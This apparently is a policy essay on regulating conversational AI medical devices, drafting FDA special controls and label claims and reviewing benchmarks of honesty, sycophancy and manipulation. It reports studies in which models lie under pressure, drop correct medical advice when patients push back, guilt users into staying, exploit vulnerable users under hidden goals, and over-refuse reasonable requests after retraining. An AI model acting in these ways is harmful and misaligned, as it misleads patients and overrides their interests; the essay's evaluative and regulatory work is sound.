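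These controls suit an app with fixed lessons, because a reviewer can read everything a patient will see. A conversational device implements a therapy only in the sense that it tends to respond as the therapy prescribes. The depression device would also contradict the required warning. The controls for its new type would have to cover behavior, and one of them might read as follows (this is an invented draft, based on the three conversations that a check for false statements would have passed):

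> Nonclinical testing of the device, as configured for sale, must demonstrate that under each labeled condition of use and each foreseeable pressure from the patient, the device does not exceed a justified rate of: (1) praising a plan to withdraw from work, family or treatment without asking why; (2) responding to a report of worsening symptoms without advising the patient to contact the prescriber; (3) discouraging the patient from ending a session or spending time with other people; or (4) advising the patient to contact the prescriber when qualified clinicians would consider it unnecessary. Clinicians independent of the manufacturer must validate the grading. Labeling must state the patient groups, languages and conversation lengths that the manufacturer tested.

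Because of the fourth item, a device can't pass simply by sending everyone to the doctor. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would also count unnecessary escalation as a failure, and would have manufacturers test for excessive reassurance and coercive language.

The weak point of the draft is the phrase "a justified rate", which leaves the limit to each review. A fixed number would hold every company to the same limit and make results easier to compare. But nobody yet knows how often flattery leads to harm in depressed patients, so any number written into a regulation today would be close to a guess. Setting the limit in each review is more defensible for the first few devices, although reviewers might then accept whatever rate the first company achieved.

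That company would also have unusual influence over the wording. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who requests class II status through De Novo must propose draft special controls and explain how those controls provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer with a well-behaved product would have reason to propose strict controls, since later competitors would have to meet them.

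A device that doesn't meet the special controls falls outside the device type. Unless it fits another type, it is in class III and is legally adulterated if the company sells it without premarket approval. The FDA can also decline a De Novo request if nobody can devise special controls to mitigate the risks. The regulatory route for a conversational device may therefore depend on whether its behavior can be tested.

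### As a claim on the label

The most visible option is to tell patients and prescribers about the behavior. A label might state that the device praised a plan to withdraw, without asking about the reasons, in fewer than 1 in 200 test conversations of up to 40 turns. The manufacturer would need evidence for the number, and the wording would have to accurately convey what the number covers.

Under section 502 of the Act, a device is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading in any respect, and the law takes omissions into account. The government can seize misbranded devices, ask a court to stop their sale, and prosecute. A misdemeanor conviction doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. A label that calls a device "honest" because it rarely states falsehoods could be misleading if the device often omits warnings patients need.

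A company can't suggest that going through the 510(k) process amounts to official approval either. Under 21 CFR 807.97, which UpDoc's clearance letter cites, doing so misbrands the device.

The rules for premarket approval apply a similar standard to what companies tell the FDA. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), an omission can count as a false statement of material fact if it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about safety or effectiveness, even if the applicant didn't intend to mislead. Regulators could apply the same test to a chatbot's omissions. The software that told a worsening patient several true things and left her believing she needn't call her doctor would fail it.

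The threat of a misbranding charge gives companies a reason to leave behavioral claims in the risk file and off the label. A regulator that wanted patients to see the test results would probably have to require companies to disclose them, as the draft control does for the conditions tested.

### Abuse-deterrent opioids

The FDA has allowed labels of this kind for opioid painkillers. An abuse-deterrent tablet resists crushing or dissolving, which makes the drug harder to snort or inject. The claim concerns how the product behaves when people deliberately misuse it, including in ways nobody tried in the laboratory. The FDA's 2015 guidance on these drugs sorts the evidence into four categories:

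1. Laboratory studies, in which technicians crush, heat and dissolve the tablets to see how much of the drug they can extract.
2. Pharmacokinetic studies, which measure how quickly the drug reaches the blood when volunteers take the product intact and after tampering.
3. Studies of abuse potential, in which recreational drug users rate how much they like the altered product and whether they would take it again.
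4. Studies after the product goes on sale, which examine whether abuse has actually fallen.

Purdue Pharma replaced the original OxyContin with a harder tablet in August 2010. In April 2013 the FDA approved labeling for the new tablet based on the kinds of evidence available before sale. The cautious wording described physical and chemical properties "expected to" make injection difficult and reduce snorting, and noted that abuse by both routes, and by mouth, was still possible.

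The FDA also required studies of what happened after the change, and presented the results to its advisers in September 2020. Injecting and snorting of OxyContin had declined among people entering or being assessed for drug treatment. The studies did not establish that the new tablet had reduced overdoses. Researchers had trouble isolating its effect because during the same years states were closing clinics that prescribed opioids carelessly, and because people who seek treatment aren't representative of everyone who misuses the drug.

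Some users switched to other drugs. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018 that, after the reformulation, heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Reformulating Opana ER, another opioid, shifted abuse from snorting to injection, and in 2017 the FDA asked its manufacturer, Endo, to take the drug off the market.

The depression device could lead to a similar substitution. A patient whose plans it questions might take them to a general-purpose chatbot that praises them, and testing the device alone would not reveal this. Following the example of the opioid labels, a manufacturer could first describe what it measured in prepared conversations, and claim a benefit to patients only after studying patients. The analogy is weaker for evidence collected before sale. A tablet's composition stays the same until its manufacturer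 changes it, but a device maker that rents its foundation model from a supplier may not be able to promise that the model will stay the same.

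## Honesty as a property that can be tested

A manufacturer that wants to claim a model is honest, whether on a label or in a confidential risk file, has to decide what to measure. Researchers use "honesty" for at least five properties of a language model, and a model can have one without the others.

| Property | What an honest device does | How a tester can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | Gives correct answers | Compare its answers with reference answers |
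| Calibration | Is as confident as its record justifies | Compare its stated confidence with how often it is right |
| Consistency under pressure | Doesn't assert what its own answers elsewhere indicate is false | Ask the same question with and without a reason to lie |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Doesn't bend its answers to please the patient | Keep the medical facts fixed and vary what the patient wants to hear |
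| Disclosure of limits | Says that it is software and what it can't do | Ask it, and compare the reply with the actual product |

An accuracy metric captures only factual accuracy. The other four can fail in a device that scores well on medical exams.

### Two devices with the same accuracy

Suppose testers put the same 100 questions to two devices (the numbers are invented):

| | Device A | Device B |
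| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 20 |
| Admissions of ignorance | 15 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Guess rate | 5 / 20 = 25% | 20 / 20 = 100% |

The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the device did not get right. A patient can expect an answer from Device A to be right 94% of the time (80 of 85), compared with 80% for Device B.

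This is a rough measure of calibration, because it records only whether the device answered. A fuller test requires a confidence level with each answer and checks whether about 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. But Device B could still be perfectly calibrated by attaching "80% sure" to every answer, which wouldn't help a patient tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes guess rates under the name "hallucination rate". This rate has a different denominator from the hallucination rate that the FDA's advisers wanted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

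In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reported a guess rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its guess rate. Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong. For a device that patients use alone at home, Carbon's profile looks safer, though an accuracy table would rank it below Fable 5.1.

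Accuracy and guess rate can also change independently from one model to the next. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than its predecessor (67.2% against 65.4%) but guessed more (72.6% against 63.6%). The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed less than its predecessor (51% against 92%) and was no less accurate.

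A low guess rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that declines nearly every hard question will score well and be of little use. At one point the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' board, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A manufacturer would have to report accuracy alongside the guess rate and run the test on its own device.

### How MASK separates lying from error

A wrong answer can come from ignorance, or from a model that gives the right answer in other circumstances. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test to tell these apart. It works in three steps:

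1. The testers pick a proposition whose truth they know, and write a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false about it.
2. They ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count a lie.
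3. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, reduces each response to a plain value such as "yes" or "11.4%". A program then compares the values. A belief that differs from the truth is an error, and a statement under pressure that differs from the belief is a lie.

The depression device's system prompt might urge it to keep patients enrolled. Suppose a patient then asks whether the program has been proven to prevent relapse, which it hasn't. If the device says "no" when asked neutrally but "yes" to this patient, it has lied. If it says "yes" both times, it is wrong but hasn't lied. If it tells the patient that many people find the program valuable, MASK counts that as an evasion rather than a lie.

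"Belief" here means only a stable pattern of answers. The testers write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and they don't check for an intent to deceive.

Ren and colleagues list rates of lying for ten models across 1,500 examples, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Companies have since replaced those models, so the ranking is out of date. More usefully, models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so accuracy was a poor proxy for honesty in that group. The automated verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a 150-example sample, which is good enough for comparing models but leaves a lot of room for error in a claim about rare events.

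MASK would need changes before a device maker could rely on it. Its honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so a device that evaded every question would score 100%. MASK also excludes omissions by design, so the software that falsely reassured the worsening patient would pass.

The pressures would also need to change. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses. Two carry over easily to a medical product. One is a system prompt that contains private facts and encourages the model to give a false account of them, and the other is a request to confirm an earlier falsehood. Requests to write disinformation are less relevant to patients.

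### Illogical requests about drugs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Ordinary training can encourage it. Developers adjust models according to how people judge their responses, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* points out that a model seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy with requests that made no sense. The researchers took 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name, and asked five models for text that treated the two names as different drugs. A patient might make such a request by accident, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. The researchers had already shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly, so ignorance couldn't explain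 a false answer.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

The team then trained two of the smaller models on 300 illogical requests paired with refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the training set, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests, up from 12 before the training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the retrained Llama3-8B complied with only 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance. Twenty requests are too few to show whether they are right, but a device that refused a quarter of reasonable requests would frustrate patients. GPT-4o-mini would still have received a perfect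 score on a test that counted only refusals of illogical requests.

### Newer models under pressure

Those models are now old, and patients rarely stop after one message. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) contains 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief and pushes harder each turn. The patient cites personal experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. A physician reviewed the safe answer for every case.

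Across 20 models, the rate of unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% at the first message to 75.7% at the last. Most of the rise came at the second message, when the patient appealed to personal experience and the rate reached 58.5%. Instructions against sycophancy reduced the average rate over all five turns from 58.0% to 43.9%. The models did worst when patients with worrying symptoms resisted seeking care, which is when it is most important that a device for home use not agree with them.

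In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) got much lower figures from newer consumer models. They gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any medical information. The wrong diagnosis was either a disease close to the right one, an unrelated disease, or a disease the researchers had invented.

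| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average of nine models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopts the patient's diagnosis (close to the right one) | 10.7% | 15.7% | 32.1% |
| Changes its leading diagnosis at all (same cases) | 29.5% | 41.5% | |
| Adopts an invented disease | 0% | 2.8% | |

Both models often abandoned their own diagnosis when the patient suggested one, though they usually didn't adopt the patient's. On exam-style cases, each model's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points when the patient named a similar disease. Counting only agreement with the patient would have missed much of this drop.

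The experiment included two control patients. One asked a neutral follow-up question, and the other expressed mild doubt without naming a disease. Doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. The neutral question changed far fewer for most models, but Luna still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated at the highest confidence. Some of Luna's changes therefore look like instability, which an evaluator without the neutral control would have attributed to the patient's influence.

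High stated confidence did little to keep the models from abandoning a diagnosis. They rated nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, but when met with mild doubt they dropped between 26.7% and 93.5% of the diagnoses they had rated highest, depending on the model.

The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. Models adopted that patient's diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations. Manoranjan and colleagues connect this to the case of Joe Riley, a man with leukemia whose AI wrongly convinced him he had a rare complication. He refused his oncologist's treatment until it was too late and died of the cancer.

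The two studies used different methods, so the gap between 75.7% and 10.7% is not evidence of progress between August and October. Joy and Farhan tested mostly smaller or older models, demanded agreement outright, and counted a mixed answer as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all. Manoranjan and colleagues counted changes of diagnosis and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

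The effect of pressure on a model also depends on its timing. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ping et al., 2026) reports that made-up sources increased sycophancy when they came with the question, but reduced it when they came after the model had answered. A sycophancy rate therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states who applied the pressure, how, and when.

### What the FDA has heard

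The FDA's advisers heard about some of these problems at their meeting on the hypothetical depression device. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, named sycophancy and poor metacognition as two major vulnerabilities of language models. By poor metacognition, he meant that models fail to notice that a question is wrong or impossible and still express high confidence. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, warned that sycophantic design could create risks in consumer products, and Brooke Trainum, a specialist in practice policy, warned that the models can overpromise and mislead.

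The committee did not include sycophancy in its list of risks and paid more attention to disclosure. After two researchers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, its members recommended labeling that tells patients they are talking to an AI.

Honesty is probably the easiest of the five properties to test, because testers know the right answer in advance. A device labeled as an AI could still claim to be human in its thirtieth conversation with a lonely patient, so testers can ask "are you a real person?" at many points and in many moods. They can also check for false claims about what the device can do, such as telling a patient in crisis that it has alerted her doctor when it has no way to do so. It is less clear whether telling patients the truth changes how they behave. Trainum said that people often ignore frequent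 alerts, and committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot stop people from trusting software too much.

On December 1, 2025, Ong, Agnew and four colleagues sent the FDA a submission, published by Stanford HAI (2025), Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. (Ong is also one of the researchers behind *The Patient Is Always Right?*.) They made six recommendations:

- Develop benchmarks that draw on clinicians' expertise.
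- Require developers to give testers access to the version of the model that users actually see.
- Require companies to report performance evaluations and safety protocols.
- Appoint a trusted third party to evaluate mental health chatbots.
- Make companies designate which products are for therapy.
- Ensure that chatbot design prevents sycophancy and parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided emotional attachments.

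The request for access would matter even for an authorized device, because testers need the product as configured. The last recommendation is harder to turn into a rule, because the submission sets no limit on sycophancy and its signatories concede that they lack definitive evidence on how to reduce it. If "prevents" means a rate of zero, none of the models in the 2026 experiments would qualify.

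### Prognosis, role-play and encouragement

Some good clinical conduct looks dishonest if a test checks only whether something important was left out. A woman with advanced cancer asks a device about the side effects of her treatment and adds that she doesn't want to know how long she has. If the device leaves out her prognosis, it omits something important and true, yet few people would call it dishonest. By contrast, the patient who asked whether to call her doctor had asked for the information the software left out.

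Testers could separate the two cases by what the patient requested and what she has to decide. The device may stay silent about the prognosis as long as it says nothing false, answers if she changes her mind, and makes clear that the information exists. If she has to choose between more treatment and going home, silence could distort her choice, so the device should tell her that the prognosis is relevant to the decision and ask again whether she wants to discuss it with her doctor.

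Role-play raises a different problem because the device says false things openly. A man rehearsing a difficult call might ask the software to play his sister, and it might reply, "You never answered my messages." Nobody is deceived, which is why MASK leaves out obvious role-play. Role-play should be exempt only when the patient has agreed to pretend, so the exemption shouldn't cover a device that introduces itself as a therapist with twenty years of experience. Testers can interrupt the scene with a sincere question, such as whether the patient should stop his medication, and check that the device drops the role to answer it.

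Encouragement is the hardest of the three to grade. "You will get through this" is a prediction that nobody can support, but a good therapist has to say hopeful things. "Most people recover with this program" is a factual claim, and a grader can check whether the manufacturer has data to support it. Graders can therefore skip expressions of support and check only statements about facts and probabilities.

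A paired test would help with the borderline cases. The device receives the same history twice, once from a patient who asks calmly and once from a patient who pleads for good news. It may change its tone but should give the same estimate of recovery both times. But warmth and accuracy may be hard to combine. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer endorsed users' false beliefs more often.

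### A draft criterion for sycophancy

For the depression device, an acceptance criterion fixed before testing might limit sycophancy as follows (the numbers are invented):

> Independent clinicians prepare conversations in which a patient reports symptoms that call for contacting the prescriber. If the device, as configured for sale, advises the patient to do so, the patient objects in three further messages without adding clinical information. The device withdraws or contradicts its advice in no more than 1 in 100 conversations under each of these pressures: plain disagreement, distress, a claim that friends or online sources disagree, and a demand for agreement. In matched conversations where the patient adds facts that make contacting the prescriber unnecessary, the device changes its advice at least 90 times in 100.

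The last sentence stops a device from passing by never changing its answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly gives its top score only to a model that neither gives in nor becomes "unhelpfully rigid". A separate accuracy criterion would have to cover whether the device gives the advice in the first place.

The limit of 1 in 100 is demanding. In Joy and Farhan's test, even the model with the lowest rate of unsafe agreement, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed with the patient at some point in 50.3% of conversations. That test was different, and a manufacturer could improve on a general-purpose model, but the improvement would have to be large.

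The most serious objection is that a patient's disagreement is evidence that the device is wrong. Patients know things about their bodies that they don't put into words, and some people with rare diseases get a diagnosis only because they keep arguing. Suppose the device's advice is right in 90% of cases, and that patients object to 20% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. Patients then object to right advice in 18% of all cases and to wrong advice in 6%, so an objection lowers the chance that the advice is right from 90% to 75%. A well-calibrated device should become less confident when a patient objects. The draft tests only conversations in which the device was initially right, so it can't detect a device that sticks to wrong advice as firmly as to right advice.

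The manufacturer could partly answer this objection by letting the device express doubt and ask more questions without changing its advice. This works here because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. An unnecessary call to the prescriber takes a few minutes, but a missed deterioration could kill the patient, so at 75% the device should still tell the patient to call. A device that names diseases has no similarly safe answer, so this criterion would suit it poorly.

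## Non-manipulation as a property that can be tested

In one of the three invented conversations, the device makes a patient feel guilty about going out with a friend. The conversation would pass nearly every honesty test, because the device says nothing false, doesn't change its answer to please him, and doesn't pretend to be human. Most people would still call this manipulation, so a manufacturer that wants to claim its device doesn't manipulate patients has to define the term.

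### Four accounts of manipulation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), people typically distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons and evidence to weigh, while coercion uses incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a person to resist them. Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices. For example, a surgeon might say that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to it. Both figures are true and the surgeon has to mention one first, but choosing the wording for its effect may still be manipulative.

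Many philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, but almost nothing a chatbot does, since patients think about the replies they read. A regulator who adopted it would prohibit very little in a medical device. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which would include a graphic picture of the dangers of smoking and might stop a device from being warm to patients.

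Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A device could pass a test based on this definition by explaining its methods. But the test would miss nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to the people they target and are commonly called manipulation. Disclosure also may not protect patients. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users who recognized a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

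On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention to the wrong thing. Non-manipulation in this sense requires more of a device than honesty does, because true statements can still cause misplaced guilt. The account doesn't obviously cover nagging, which needn't mislead anyone.

The pressure account does cover nagging. Under it, an influence is manipulative if it penalizes refusal without going as far as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but agrees in order to stay on good terms. A device that acted hurt when a patient disagreed with it or logged off would apply the same kind of pressure.

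### Influence that clinicians already use

A therapist's job is to change how patients think and act, so a definition of manipulation has to leave room for ordinary therapy. Three accepted practices show how difficult that is:

- In motivational interviewing, a counselor might ask a heavy drinker open questions and reflect back mainly the parts of his answers that favor drinking less, so that he hears himself argue for change.
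- In paradoxical intention, a therapist asks someone with insomnia to lie in bed and try to stay awake, because straining to fall asleep can itself prevent sleep.
- An adherence reminder might tell a patient that his daughter wants him around for a long time and ask whether he has taken his tablets.

The table applies the four accounts to these practices and to the device that kept a patient from his friend. The verdicts are debatable, particularly in the first column, which uses the looser version of bypassing reason.

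| | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivational interviewing | No | Yes, if he doesn't notice the selection | No, the reasons are his own | No |
| Paradoxical intention, unexplained | Partly | Yes | Yes, if she misunderstands the aim | No |
| Reminder about a daughter | Partly | No | Only if it is untrue or causes excessive guilt | Yes |
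| Device that talks a patient into staying | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

The hidden-influence account does worst here. It casts doubt on motivational interviewing but doesn't classify the device as manipulative, because the device was obviously trying to get the patient to stay. The pressure account classifies the device as manipulative, but also the reminder. The trickery account comes closest to ordinary judgment, and a therapist who uses paradoxical intention can satisfy it by explaining the aim first. But graders applying it would have to decide how much guilt is excessive, and they would probably disagree.

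The reminder and the device use similar methods, and differ mainly in what they push the patient to do. The patient has agreed to take the tablets as his treatment. Staying in the app past good night is no part of treating depression, and giving up an evening with a friend works against it. A regulator already has a document that states what the treatment is for, so it could tie its definition to the intended use:

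> The device manipulates a patient if it uses the patient's feelings, relationships or circumstances as a reason or pressure to do something the labeled treatment does not call for.

This draft borrows a definition from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) that graders could apply to sales chatbots. A reply counted as exploitative if any sentence used something the customer had disclosed as a reason or as pressure to accept the seller's option, decide at once, or stop asking other people. Empathy and plain explanations of cost didn't count.

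The labeled purpose can't justify every method, though. A device could promote a patient's treatment by telling him his daughter would be ashamed of him, and the draft would allow it. The regulator would need to prohibit some acts outright.

### Measuring what the device writes

Testers can measure the text a device produces, the beliefs and choices of the people who read it, or how those people fare later. The text is the easiest to measure, and most tests measure only that.

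*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own interests. It gave each model 660 prompts, took one response to each, and used three language models to grade the responses. Its six categories included sycophancy, favoring the developer's brand, and "user retention", which meant fostering a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is.

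On average, the graders found a dark pattern in 48% of responses. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all three. User retention appeared in 77% of responses to prompts in its category. These figures don't show how often models manipulate people in ordinary use, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behavior. The single-message format could also have hidden some of it. Sycophancy appeared in only 13% of responses, which is consistent with Joy and Farhan's results, where most of the unsafe agreement came after the first message. *CogManip* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks still rely mainly on single-turn tests.

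In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six finished companionship apps at a moment much like the one in the invented conversation. A language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with each app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The most common tactic was to make the user feel that they were leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss.

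The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker sells for wellness, produced no manipulative replies in 200 farewells. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The result suggests that a product for emotional support doesn't need these tactics, though users might get different replies after months with an app than after four messages.

### Models that single out vulnerable people

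Averages can hide a device that manipulates only a few patients. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed how such a device could arise without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Some simulated users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to act on those temptations.

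When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored about the same as before the training. Mixing in safety data barely reduced the behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes helped and sometimes backfired. In a travel-booking task, the filtered model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking at all.

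A disposition claim should therefore list signs of dependence or gullibility among the pressures it covers.

Williams and colleagues had no real users, and their model is now old. Two years later, Jiang and colleagues found similar targeting in models that they hadn't trained on user ratings. They had 15 models play the customer service chatbots of fictional companies and collected 619,600 replies in 12 fields, including health. Their method has four steps:

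1. They ask the model 20 times to choose between two options, and keep the scenario only if it has a clear favorite.
2. In the system prompt, they tell the model to get the customer to take the other option.
3. They write the customer's message in two versions that differ by one sentence, such as whether money is extremely tight or not an issue.
4. Two LLM judges check whether each reply uses that sentence as a lever.

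The targeting effect is the extra rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers:

τ = (V_goal − V_none) − (C_goal − C_none)

Suppose the hidden goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 20% for vulnerable customers and from 2% to 10% for the matched controls (invented numbers). The effect is the difference between the two increases, 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. The effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries across the nine open-source models, and 19.4 and 21.6 points for the newest Gemini model in the test. In one example, a model told that its goal was company policy talked a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a developer can apparently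 prevent most of this behavior.

Device reviewers could use the same method. Unlike members of the public, they can ask the manufacturer for its system prompt, remove any commercial instructions, and see what changes in the model's responses.

Grading the replies is a weak point. Jiang and colleagues also asked other language models, without giving them any examples, whether a reply exploited the customer. The best of these models averaged 62% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Classifiers trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. But these classifiers missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of controls, possibly because comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words. An automated grader might therefore be least reliable for vulnerable patients, who most need protection.

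### Measuring choices and later welfare

A manipulative reply does no further harm if the patient ignores it. To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds, mostly out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

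In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells. Those who read the pleading one found it manipulative and said it would make them more likely to quit the app and warn others. Those who read the "one more thing" reply also rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more inclined to quit or complain. A company that waited for complaints could therefore miss this reply, which was the most effective tactic.

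*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 233 people. According to Jiang and colleagues, advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of participants choosing the worse option five to eight times as high, yet participants rated them as helpful.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study by a leading laboratory of manipulation by AI models. It had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read one-sided cards. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive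 anyone.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's minds about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while casting doubt on the person's surroundings was associated with more. The frequency of manipulative tactics was therefore a poor guide to how much the model changed people's minds.

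The model influenced participants least on health, where they found it repetitive. That offers little reassurance about the depression device, because the participants were choosing between invented supplements, and Akbulut and colleagues note that they didn't test mental health.

Honest persuasion changes minds too, so a change of mind alone isn't evidence of manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. A device that treats depression needs some of that ability. Testers would have to look at the device's words and the patient's choice together, and ask whether the patient moved toward or away from the goal of the treatment.

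The patient's later welfare matters most when a regulator weighs benefits against risks, but researchers know the least about it. De Freitas and colleagues measured an extra minute or two of chat but didn't measure whether anyone became lonelier. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause real harm. Some researchers simulate the long-term effects, but a simulation only gives another model's prediction of how a patient would decline.

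The effect on a patient's welfare can't define manipulation either. A device might shame a patient into taking his tablets, and many people would object to the method even if he recovered as a result. The EU's ban on manipulative AI might not cover such a case, because it applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

### Whether a list of prohibited acts is enough

A manufacturer could object that manipulation is too contested to regulate. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits everything people call manipulation. If they are right, two reviewers could both use the word correctly and still disagree about a transcript, and a manufacturer couldn't know in advance what it had to prove.

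A regulator could avoid the argument by listing prohibited acts. Sunstein similarly thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law in general if it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. For the depression device, the list might prohibit pleading with a patient to stay, claiming to need the patient, inventing urgency, withholding information to prolong a session, and discouraging a second opinion.

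Graders can apply such a list consistently. The two researchers who classified farewells had an agreement score of at least 0.91 on every app, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges who applied Jiang and colleagues' more general definition of exploitation had a score of 0.60. The tasks were different, but concrete acts are probably easier to recognize than exploitation defined in general terms.

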